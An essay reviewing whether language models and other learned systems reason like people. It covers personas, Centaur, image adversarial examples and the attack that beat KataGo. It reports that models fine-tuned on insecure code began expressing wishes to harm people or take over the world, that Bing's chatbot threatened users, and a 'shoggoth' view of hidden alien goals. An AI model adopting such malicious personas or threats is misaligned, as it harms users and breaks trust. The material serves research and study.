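Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that even pre-training leads to human-like thinking. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that text can be much harder to predict than to write. For example, someone can multiply the primes 101 and 103, then write the product, 10,403, followed by the two primes. To predict the primes after reading only the product, a model has to factor it, which becomes extremely hard for large numbers. The model also has to predict which nonsense words a person will make up, when that person is free to write any. Yudkowsky concludes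 that predicting text is a different and harder task than being a person, so it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do.

In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to the comparison of difficulty, arguing that a brain also predicts its own sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering people who thought a model couldn't become more capable than the people whose text it learned from. He seems right that it can, since the objective keeps rewarding better predictions even past the level any person could reach.

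But whether a model thinks like a person is a separate question. Another reader noted that for this question it matters whether the two tasks differ, not which is harder. They differ most in cases like the prime numbers, and no current model predicts large primes well. We learn little about how an imperfect predictor works from what a perfect one would need.

Soares and Yudkowsky illustrate the argument in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page of the supplement to their 2025 book. An actress learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. She doesn't become drunk by doing this, and her predictions would suffer if she did, because she might forget whether she was predicting Alice or Carol. They expect that a model that predicts angry people or people on drugs won't become angry or drugged either.

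Soares and Yudkowsky also consider the objection that people often predict anger by getting a little angry themselves and noticing what they would do. They answer that this works because people have similar brains, so each person can use their own as a template for another's. A language model starts out with nothing like a human brain, so it has no such template. They add that good reasoning about an uncertain event usually keeps track of several possibilities instead of acting out one of them in detail.

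This is a good argument that a model needn't enter the states it predicts, but a weaker one that it shares none of the steps people use. Being drunk would hinder the actress, but she couldn't predict what a sober accountant would write after "36 + 59 =" without somehow doing the sum. The actress is also an odd example because, apart from being sober, she works almost exactly like the people she is predicting.

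### When copying the steps might pay

A network starts with no template, but the people whose text it learns from resemble one another. It could learn what they have in common, use that to predict every writer, and learn separately only how they differ. This might be more efficient than learning to predict each kind of writer from scratch.

Some predictions also seem to require particular kinds of reasoning. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can't continue reliably unless it can multiply. They also describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that a system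 can predict something without simulating it, but that the more detailed the prediction has to be, the closer the system comes to containing a simulation.

These examples show that the model needs the same information as a person, and perhaps some of the same intermediate results, but not that it needs the same steps. Claude answers 36 + 59 correctly without carrying, so it evidently learned from training to produce the writers' answers without learning their method. This makes sense if people mostly do such sums in their heads and write down only the answer. A worked solution includes the steps, and a model that writes them out and uses them follows the same steps as the writer.

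So we might expect a model that learns to imitate people to copy their process more faithfully when they write out their steps than when they work silently. Rhyming verse is a partial exception, because Claude plans its rhymes ahead even though poets rarely publish the rhymes they considered.

Reading times also provide some evidence on whether models' difficulties become more human-like as their predictions improve. People tend to read a word more slowly when a language model assigns it a low probability (high surprisal). If models improved at prediction by reproducing more of what readers do, surprisal from larger models should match reading times better, but Shah and colleagues report that it doesn't necessarily. Larger models may be using knowledge that most readers lack, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would expect.

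### Playing a part

A chatbot behaves like one particular character, even though the model behind it predicts text in general. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this can come from prediction alone. A developer puts a hidden passage before the conversation, describing a helpful assistant and giving some sample dialogue. The most probable continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say. As the conversation grows, it adds to the description and can override it, so users can lead the chatbot into a quite different role. After Microsoft added a version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, the chatbot told some users it loved them and threatened others. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue AIs are both familiar characters in the training text.

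"Role play with large language models" (Shanahan et al., 2023) argues that a language model is more like an improviser who hasn't decided which character to play than an actor who has studied one part in advance. At each point, the text so far fits many characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person playing the game picks an object and answers questions about it. They argue that a chatbot doesn't pick an object and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot might name a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, it might name a vase, which fits all the earlier answers equally well. A person who had chosen a teapot couldn't honestly change the answer to a vase.

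The game is a good test because the person and the chatbot could give the same 20 answers, yet regenerating the chatbot's last reply reveals a difference in process. That difference depends on how the chatbot plays, though. Shanahan and colleagues note that a developer could easily give a chatbot a hidden monologue where it writes down an object at the start. Many current chatbots do write hidden reasoning before they reply, so they could play the game much as a person does.

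### From role play to persona

Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models that had only been pre-trained. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short statement of an idea Marks and colleagues develop at length, agrees that the assistant is pure role play at that stage and claims that the same basic picture holds after later training. On this view, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant.

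The best evidence comes from training with surprising side effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the same training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would write the code.

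Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model starts by treating the Assistant as malicious with probability 0.01, careless with probability 0.09, and competent and honest with probability 0.90. Suppose also that these characters would write insecure code without being asked with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01, respectively. By Bayes's rule, seeing the Assistant write this code raises the probability that it is malicious to about 0.13 and lowers the probability that it is competent and honest to about 0.15. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might have written it, and the probabilities would hardly change. Marks and colleagues think the evidence is somewhat too weak to show that further training is only this kind of updating, but the view does fit this pattern.

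Another team looked for personas inside GPT-4o and found an internal pattern that was more active after this kind of training. Strengthening the pattern increased the bad behavior, and weakening it reduced the behavior. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the reuse of old patterns look more common than it is.

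The idea also accounts for some odd statements. A Claude model that was running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody would have trained it to say this, but its training text includes many people who wear blazers. The statement is human-like, but Claude has no body, so the statement can't have come from observing its own clothes.

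Marks and colleagues concede that models sometimes make mistakes that no ordinary character would make. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it did, answered no, and then apologized and said yes. They suspect the model was trying to combine two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who answers no to simple yes-or-no sums and one who is knowledgeable. This may be right, but it makes their account harder to refute, since almost any strange behavior could be explained as a bad portrayal of a character. They do say that behavior extremely unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their account.

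Even if the account is entirely correct, it doesn't show that the model works like a person. It concerns the character that the model portrays, and an author can portray a character without sharing the character's way of thinking. For example, a novelist can write a convincing chess champion by looking up the moves. Treating Claude as a person might help someone predict how it will respond to an insult, but it wouldn't help them work out how Claude adds numbers.

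### Is there anyone behind the character?

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what else a model contains. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals. This view pictures the model as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Soares and Yudkowsky also speak of a mask with something not very human-like behind it. At the other extreme, the model has no goals and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. In between, training might have produced a simple mechanism that switches between personas to achieve something, such as keeping users engaged, even if no persona has that aim.

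Marks and colleagues give a reason to doubt the shoggoth view. Once a model can simulate people pursuing goals, adapting that ability is a simple way to produce a helpful assistant, so training probably favors this over building a new kind of agent. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. They accept that the argument may weaken as developers extend the later training or train models for work unlike anything people do.

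One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the user announces the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across many variants of the experiment, the same model before its later training typically gave each result a probability of about one half.

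The outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on which task the Assistant prefers, and the user was the one speaking. So later training seems to have changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's own lines. This doesn't require a shoggoth, since a preference could affect nearby text without any plan behind it. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations strongly favor any one view.

In a 2025 interview quoted by Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet, not through evolution. He thought developers could and should make them more animal-like over time. In an essay that the blogger lnebres quotes in *speaking with ghosts*, he also considers that they might stay permanently different, and that ghosts may be to animals as planes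 are to birds. The objector expects imitation to make models resemble people, but Karpathy treats it as a reason to expect them to differ from anything that evolved. The ghost image is a useful reminder that models have an unusual origin, but it is too loose to predict which steps they share with us.

### Telling the accounts apart

The other accounts do make different predictions, although more than one of them could be true of the same model.

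| Account | What it leads us to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A model playing someone who makes a mistake also works out the right answer | The model gets the wrong answer by the person's faulty method and never represents the right one |
| Role play without commitment | The model settles hidden facts about its character only when the text requires them | An early hidden choice persists and controls later replies |
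| Persona | Training in one trait brings along others that go with it in people or fiction | Side effects follow no pattern found in any character |
| Shared steps | Internal steps match people's where those steps help prediction | The model uses different steps even where people write theirs down |

Researchers could use BUGGY's subtraction errors to distinguish the first account from the last. They could ask a model to play a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and give it 42 − 25. The child would write 23. A model that was acting would probably represent the correct answer, 17, and then adjust it or set it aside. A model that shared the child's steps would subtract 2 from 5 in the units column and 2 from 4 in the tens, and wouldn't need 17. Researchers could look for representations of both numbers inside the model, then alter each one and see whether the reply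 changed. A model might well act in one task and share the steps in another, so a single result wouldn't settle the question for language models in general.

### Centaur

The clearest attempt to build a model of people by imitation is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in 2024 and described in *Nature* the following year. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. The experiments cover memory, learning, gambling and other kinds of decision.

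The team rewrote every experiment by hand as ordinary text, with each participant's session as one passage containing the instructions, the events and every choice. During the extra training, they kept Llama's original weights fixed and adjusted a small number of added ones. Given the instructions and a participant's choices so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

Researchers tested Centaur on participants whose sessions it hadn't seen. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that it outperformed every specialized model that psychologists had developed for the individual tasks. Serre and Pavlick report that it also coped with unfamiliar variations on the tasks. Its success with new participants shows that it has learned how people in general respond to a familiar task and hasn't just memorized individuals. The results on changed tasks are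 better evidence that it has learned something about people that goes beyond the tasks in its training data.

The team also found that Centaur's internal activity matched human brain scans more closely after the extra training, but Da Pelo and colleagues found much the same match in models without that training.

### What the critics found

Serre and Pavlick describe work in which Centaur sometimes predicted choices accurately even after researchers had removed the task information a participant would need. Centaur relied instead on regularities in the sequence of choices. They consider this strategy fundamentally incompatible with human decision-making.

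For example, suppose people in an experiment repeat their previous choice 75 percent of the time. A model that used only this fact could give the repeated choice a probability of 0.75 and have an average surprisal of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. A psychologist's model that estimated what each participant had learned, but left out their tendency to repeat choices, might do worse.

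Centaur is like someone watching over the participant's shoulder. An observer who noticed that a gambler kept returning to the same machine could predict the gambler's next move without knowing the rules or wanting the prize. This illustrates Yudkowsky's distinction, since predicting a gambler is a different task from gambling. The finding doesn't show that Centaur ignores the instructions when it has them. To test that, we would need to compare how well it predicts with and without them on each task.

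Another criticism is that Centaur could fit behavior that no person would show. Serre and Pavlick say its predictions often diverge from what people do in well-known experiments. Orr and colleagues add that a theory of the mind should rule out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory allows people to remember a long list better than a short one, or to recall an event more easily the longer ago it happened. They argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce either pattern if it were in the data, and cite tests of this kind by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. Centaur also has no counterpart to the time people need to react or hold back a response.

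Orr and colleagues support the point about flexibility by noting that Centaur has 70 billion weights and learned from 10 million choices, or 7,000 weights for every choice. This ratio overstates the problem, because Centaur's extra training adjusted only a small number of additional weights, and a model that had only memorized its data would have done badly on new participants. The argument about what a theory should rule out is stronger, and doesn't depend on the number of weights.

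Orr and colleagues also point out that people and Centaur haven't done the same tasks. In a go/no-go experiment, people press a button when they see some signals and hold back when they see others. Psych-101 includes such data from 463 people, who made about 150,000 responses. Centaur gets a written description of each signal, which removes much of what makes the task hard. Orr and colleagues note that nobody had given people the text version, the obvious way to make the comparison fair.

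### The two-step task

Da Pelo and colleagues tested Centaur's fit on a task that psychologists designed to distinguish two ways of learning. In a typical version, a participant chooses between two rockets. Rocket A usually flies to a red planet and rocket B to a blue one, but each sometimes goes to the other planet. On the planet, the participant makes a second choice, which may win a reward.

Suppose rocket A happens to fly to the blue planet, and the participant wins. Someone who repeats whatever led to a reward will choose A again. Someone who thinks about the routes will choose B, because B is more likely to reach the blue planet. If A had flown to the red planet and the participant had won there, both would choose A again, so only the unusual flights distinguish the two strategies. People's choices generally show some of both.

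Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models text explaining the structure of the task, without training them on people's choices in it. These models fitted people's behavior about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference wasn't statistically significant. Centaur's fit on this task is therefore poor evidence that its training on people's choices gave it a human-like process.

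Da Pelo and colleagues go further and liken systems like Centaur to airplanes, arguing that their mechanisms differ entirely from those of humans. They call inferring human-like processes from human-like outputs the "ascription fallacy", a form of affirming the consequent. But the experiment doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. The other models also learned from human text, so they and Centaur might all have picked up the same human-like way of weighing rewards, or some other method that fits the data. Finding out would require examining the models' internal workings.

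### Predicting choices and explaining them

The argument about Centaur conflates two claims. One is that it predicts people's choices across many experiments, which the results with new participants support. The other is that it explains those choices, or is at least on the way to doing so. According to Orr and colleagues, the 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, while the version in *Nature* used the phrase "unified model of cognition" only in its conclusion, and not as a strong claim. That change weakens the criticism somewhat, though the published paper still presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory.

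Orr and colleagues think Centaur is a step in the wrong direction, because a theory of cognition needs to propose mechanisms and Centaur doesn't. They call it a model of behavior without cognition. This seems right about Centaur as it stands, but it is too early to conclude that Centaur can't lead to a theory. Centaur must have some mechanism, since it produces predictions, but nobody chose that mechanism or can yet state it in terms a psychologist could test.

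Fitting a wide range of findings is also some evidence of a human-like process. Shah and colleagues, who cite Centaur as an example, argue that when a model covers many related findings, it is harder to attribute its good fit to chance or a quirk of one dataset. However, the model could still be relying on a general shortcut. For example, people's tendency to repeat their responses could help it predict behavior in many experiments.

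A good predictor can also be useful to people who want explanations. If Centaur predicts certain choices much better than a psychologist's model does, the psychologist's model is missing something, and studying those choices may reveal what it is. It might be a habit of repetition, for example. Psychologists would then have learned something about people from Centaur, even if Centaur doesn't work the way people do.

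Centaur could itself become an explanation if researchers found the steps behind its predictions. In the two-step task, they could look for an internal pattern that represents which rocket usually reaches which planet, then alter it to reverse the routes. If Centaur uses the routes as a planner does, it should then predict the opposite first choice after an unusual flight that ended in a win. Researchers can run the matching experiment on people by telling them that the rockets have swapped routes.

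## Failures on inputs chosen to cause them

Centaur's successes are measured as averages over many people's choices, and a system can do well on average while failing on inputs that almost never come up by chance. If a network labels 999 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, it will probably also get the next photograph from the same source right. But the test provides very little evidence about whether someone could find a picture that makes it fail, because 1,000 pictures are a negligible sample of all possible pictures. An *adversarial input* is one that someone constructs or searches for to make a system fail.

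These failures can expose the cue a system relies on. Geirhos and colleagues had to suspect that texture mattered before they could design a test for it, such as an image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. A search for adversarial inputs doesn't require a hypothesis about the cue, because it keeps whichever changes to the input alter the output most, and those changes must affect something the system uses.

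### Many tiny changes in one direction

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change *r* to a picture *x* that would make a network give a wrong label of their choice:

minimize the size of *r*, subject to label(*x* + *r*) = chosen label

"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2013) describes a search for the smallest change to a picture that makes a network give it a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, but an approximate search succeeded on every picture tried. In one series of photographs, the changes were so slight that a person could hardly see them, and AlexNet labeled all of the altered photographs as ostriches.

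Random changes do far less damage. When the team added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still labeled 51 percent correctly. Changes found by the search were about a sixteenth of the size and reduced accuracy to zero. Digits altered to cause errors in one network also caused a second network to get 20.3 percent wrong, while somewhat larger random changes caused it no errors.

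Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this using the weighted sum that a unit computes from its inputs. Suppose an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes increases the total, which grows by

ε × *m* × *n*

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If *m* is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the total grows by about 10.5. If the attacker instead raised or lowered each input at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and the total would typically move by only about 0.03.

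To attack a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether raising each pixel slightly would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that would increase it. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. A type of network that normally misread about 1 percent of handwritten digits misread 89.4 percent of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. These changes were larger and visible, but people could still read the digits. Even a single weighted sum that distinguished 3s from 7s went from 1.6 percent errors to 99 percent, so the weakness isn't limited to networks with many layers.

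The arithmetic is exact for one weighted sum but only approximate for a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks behave like a weighted sum on inputs close to a given picture, and found that the assumption is less accurate in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack works, but the explanation is at best incomplete, and it doesn't cover why training produces weights that give so much influence to changes people can't see.

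### Predictive features that people don't use

Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial pictures as a sign that networks hadn't learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared the networks to a Potemkin village. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the networks had learned real patterns in the pictures that people don't use.

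For a simple case, let *y* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a *feature* be any number *f*(*x*) calculated from the picture, such as a measure of furriness. A feature is useful if

average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

A feature is also *robust* if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the most harmful allowed change to each picture. Suppose two features both equal 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the attacker can shift the first by 0.1 and the second by 3. Both average 1 before the attack, so ordinary training doesn't favor either. After the attack, the first averages 0.9, but the second averages −2 and indicates the wrong animal, which makes it a *non-robust feature*.

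To test whether such features exist in real photographs, the researchers altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it a different label, then treated that label as correct. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabeled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

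The new network labeled 63.3 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained normally. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9 and 96.6 percent. The new network should have learned nothing useful from the alterations if they were meaningless quirks of the first network.

Some visible evidence for the new labels may have leaked into the training pictures. A second version of the experiment reduced this worry by using a fixed rule to set the new label from the old one, so that all the dogs might be labeled cats and all the cats ships. A network that learned from the visible animals would then call every real dog a cat. The new network still got 43.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs right, when guessing would have given 10 percent, so it must have learned largely from the alterations.

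This also helps explain why an adversarial picture made for one network can fool others, since networks trained on similar photographs probably learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the mislabeled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by adversarial pictures made for the original network.

Non-robust features are a kind of shortcut. They still predict the correct label in new photographs from the same source, just as grass in the background predicts a cow, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal that a model relies on them.

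*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the features these attacks exploit respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could change these parts without disturbing the rest of the animal. If this is right, networks and people use some of the same evidence but weigh it very differently.

Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial picture. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial pictures from which a new network couldn't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are in general, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, networks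 should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The experiment with mislabeled pictures still shows that a network can label photographs fairly well using cues its users can't see.

### Defending image networks

One remedy is adversarial training, which generates adversarial pictures during training and trains the network to label them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate on their altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 percent. After adversarial training, the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 percent.

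If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial training may make a network less accurate on ordinary photographs. It makes the network ignore cues that an attacker could reverse, but these cues also carry information about ordinary photographs. People apparently ignore much of this information too, so the less accurate network may be more human-like in this respect.

The problem was still unsolved in early 2026, even though networks had become more accurate on ordinary photographs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats the weakness as normal for these networks, and researchers still disagreed about how many causes it has.

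### Whether the same pictures affect people

People are somewhat vulnerable to altered images too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that worked on many networks at once, using a method that imitated the first stages of human vision. The altered pictures influenced the labels people chose when they had little time to look. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported that subtle alterations also influenced people. All seven researchers from the first study worked on the second, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

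In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can tell how networks label strange pictures. They used 48 computed patterns that networks confidently label as familiar objects. Two hundred people saw these patterns, each with two labels, the network's and one borrowed from another pattern, and tried to pick the network's. Ninety-eight percent of the people picked it more often than chance, and the group as a whole did so for 45 of the 48 patterns. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks share, or can share, some of the features they use to connect pictures with labels.

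These percentages are the shares of people and patterns for which the network's label was chosen more than half the time, so they don't show how strong the agreement was. Someone who picked the network's label 26 times out of 48 would count the same as someone who picked it every time. The task also offered only two answers, so a person could match a yellow pattern with "school bus" because the other label was "penguin", without thinking it looked like a bus.

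*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* supports this suspicion. It reports that people's agreement with the machine labels was weak, varied greatly from person to person and picture to picture, and seemed to reflect educated guesses from superficial features such as color. Once the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, among other things, agreement fell almost to chance. People seldom chose the machine label even for pictures on which several networks confidently agreed.

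The experiments narrow the gap between people and networks only slightly. They suggest that some of the alterations aren't pure noise to the human visual system, which fits the idea about noses and whiskers. But influencing people's hurried or forced choices is a much weaker effect than making a network switch confidently from one label to another. Veerabadran and colleagues say that networks are brittle in a way that people generally aren't, as when a network labels an altered image of an elephant as a clock, while a person might dismiss the alteration as a flaw in the image.

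The comparison somewhat favors people, however, because an attacker can calculate how every pixel affects a network's output but can't do this for a person. Researchers have therefore only tested people on pictures designed with the help of networks. Attacks are also weaker on networks they weren't designed for. The altered digits that fooled their intended network every time fooled another only about a fifth of the time. We don't know what a picture optimized directly against one person's visual system would do.

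### A weak player that beats KataGo

Networks that label photographs were never far better than people, so these failures might disappear in a system that far outperforms people. The board game Go provides a test. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it.

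KataGo, a free Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits* per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. In a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could check what KataGo's network would do in any position, but it couldn't see the weights.

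The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The team blocked this with a handwritten rule and trained a second opponent, which won in a different way. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the second opponent still won 72 percent of 50 games.

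Yet this opponent was bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about the level of a novice, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. It exploited a particular weakness to defeat a program that beats professionals.

In a typical game, the opponent gives up most of the board and leaves a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group with a loop of its own stones, and the opponent then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the entire loop. In one game the team analyzed, KataGo could have saved its stones as late as move 189. The team's Go expert judged that someone who had played for only a few months might have found a way.

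People can use the trick without a computer's help. The Go expert learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on the same public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten several more programs this way.

### Why loops cause trouble

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have difficulty judging groups that form a loop instead of branching like a tree. He also proposed that the network learns a local method of deciding whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. One way this could happen is if the network passes information about empty points from stone to stone and adds it up. On a branching group this would work, but around a loop the same information could come back and count twice, making the group look safer than it is. (This is only an illustration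 of a local method, not something anyone has found inside KataGo.)

Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop itself mattered. They took a position from a real game and changed the color of one stone. This broke the loop but hardly affected the score, and it didn't change which groups were safe or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless gave the two positions very different evaluations. The biggest internal differences appeared in a few parts of the network's 26th layer. When the team made a similar change to a loop that was already broken, those parts showed no unusual difference.

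This is good evidence that KataGo responds to loops in a way the game doesn't justify. It is weaker evidence about where the mistake begins, as the team recognized, since the error at layer 26 could come from earlier layers. Copying activity from the broken-loop position into the loop position, layer by layer, would help locate the source.

Searching further ahead helps KataGo but does not prevent these failures. In five positions examined where it had its last chance to win, KataGo chose a losing move every time, even with a billion search visits per position.

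### Attempts to fix it

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games from positions with loops. By May 2023 the original attack hardly worked, but further training raised its win rate to 47 percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One defense alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly.

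| Program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on loop positions, May 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on loop positions, December 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on loop positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on loop positions, May 2024 | Attack with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
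| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Newly trained loop attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Newly trained loop attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses stopped attacks the program had already been exposed to, made finding new ones take more computing power, and in one case limited a new attacker to winning 4 percent of games when KataGo searched more. But every defended program still lost many games to some new attacker, which usually took far less computing power to train than the program itself.

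The transformer result is evidence against convolutional networks being the cause. It doesn't rule out a local method, because a transformer could learn one too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself never meets an opponent who understands something it doesn't. Wu had described loops as normally very rare, so KataGo could have become very strong without learning to judge them.

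KataGo also fails in positions without loops, as the gift attack shows. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

### Winning without the concept

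Rushing recalls that commentators credited the program AlphaGo with profound insight after it played a famous move against the champion Lee Sedol. If a human player won at that level, we could reasonably assume that they could also tell when a large group of stones was in danger, whatever its shape. KataGo won at a higher level without this ability, so its results were good evidence that it was strong in ordinary games, but not that it had the concept behind a human expert's strength.

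KataGo may still have had a concept of a safe group, since it judges most groups extremely well and could hardly beat professionals otherwise. We also don't know whether professionals have comparable weaknesses, because nobody can train an opponent over millions of games against a professional who never learns from defeat.

Loops are less of a weakness for people. Tseng and colleagues report that, to a person, the versions of the attack look only subtly different and are about equally easy to defend against. Someone who understands why one loop is in danger can apply that to a longer loop or one with a different group inside it. KataGo learned to resist the loops in its training but still lost to new ones.

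## Predicting where a learned system will fail

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent to look for it. Most people who rely on a learned system see it do only a few things, and they generalize from those as they would with a person. Someone who watches a chatbot solve a calculus problem will probably guess that it can also add up a bill.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

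Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people predict a language model's performance. In each trial, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

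Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, since people learn little about a model's arithmetic from its answer about a sitcom. The team therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change the estimates. These changes were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, a small language model trained on the judgments correctly identified the pair that did about 81 percent of the time. A formula based only on whether the answer people had seen was right did so 60 percent of the time.

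The researchers then used the small model as a stand-in for people and compared its expectations with the real answers of eight language models. Let *b* be the probability that people would give to a correct answer. The score for each question is

*b* if the model answers correctly, and α(1 − *b*) if it answers wrongly

The number α sets how much misplaced trust matters. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99. The team averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

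GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99 percent threshold (0.379). Alpaca, a much weaker model, did best at 99 percent, with 0.392. Wrong answers account for nearly all of the score at that threshold, so GPT-4's 0.379 means people would have given it roughly a 60 percent chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong.

A stronger model can serve people worse than a weaker one, even if it can answer everything the weaker one can. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first soon learn to give it only arithmetic. Users of the second may decide that it is good at mathematics, give it equal numbers of problems from all three areas, and get wrong answers to a third of them.

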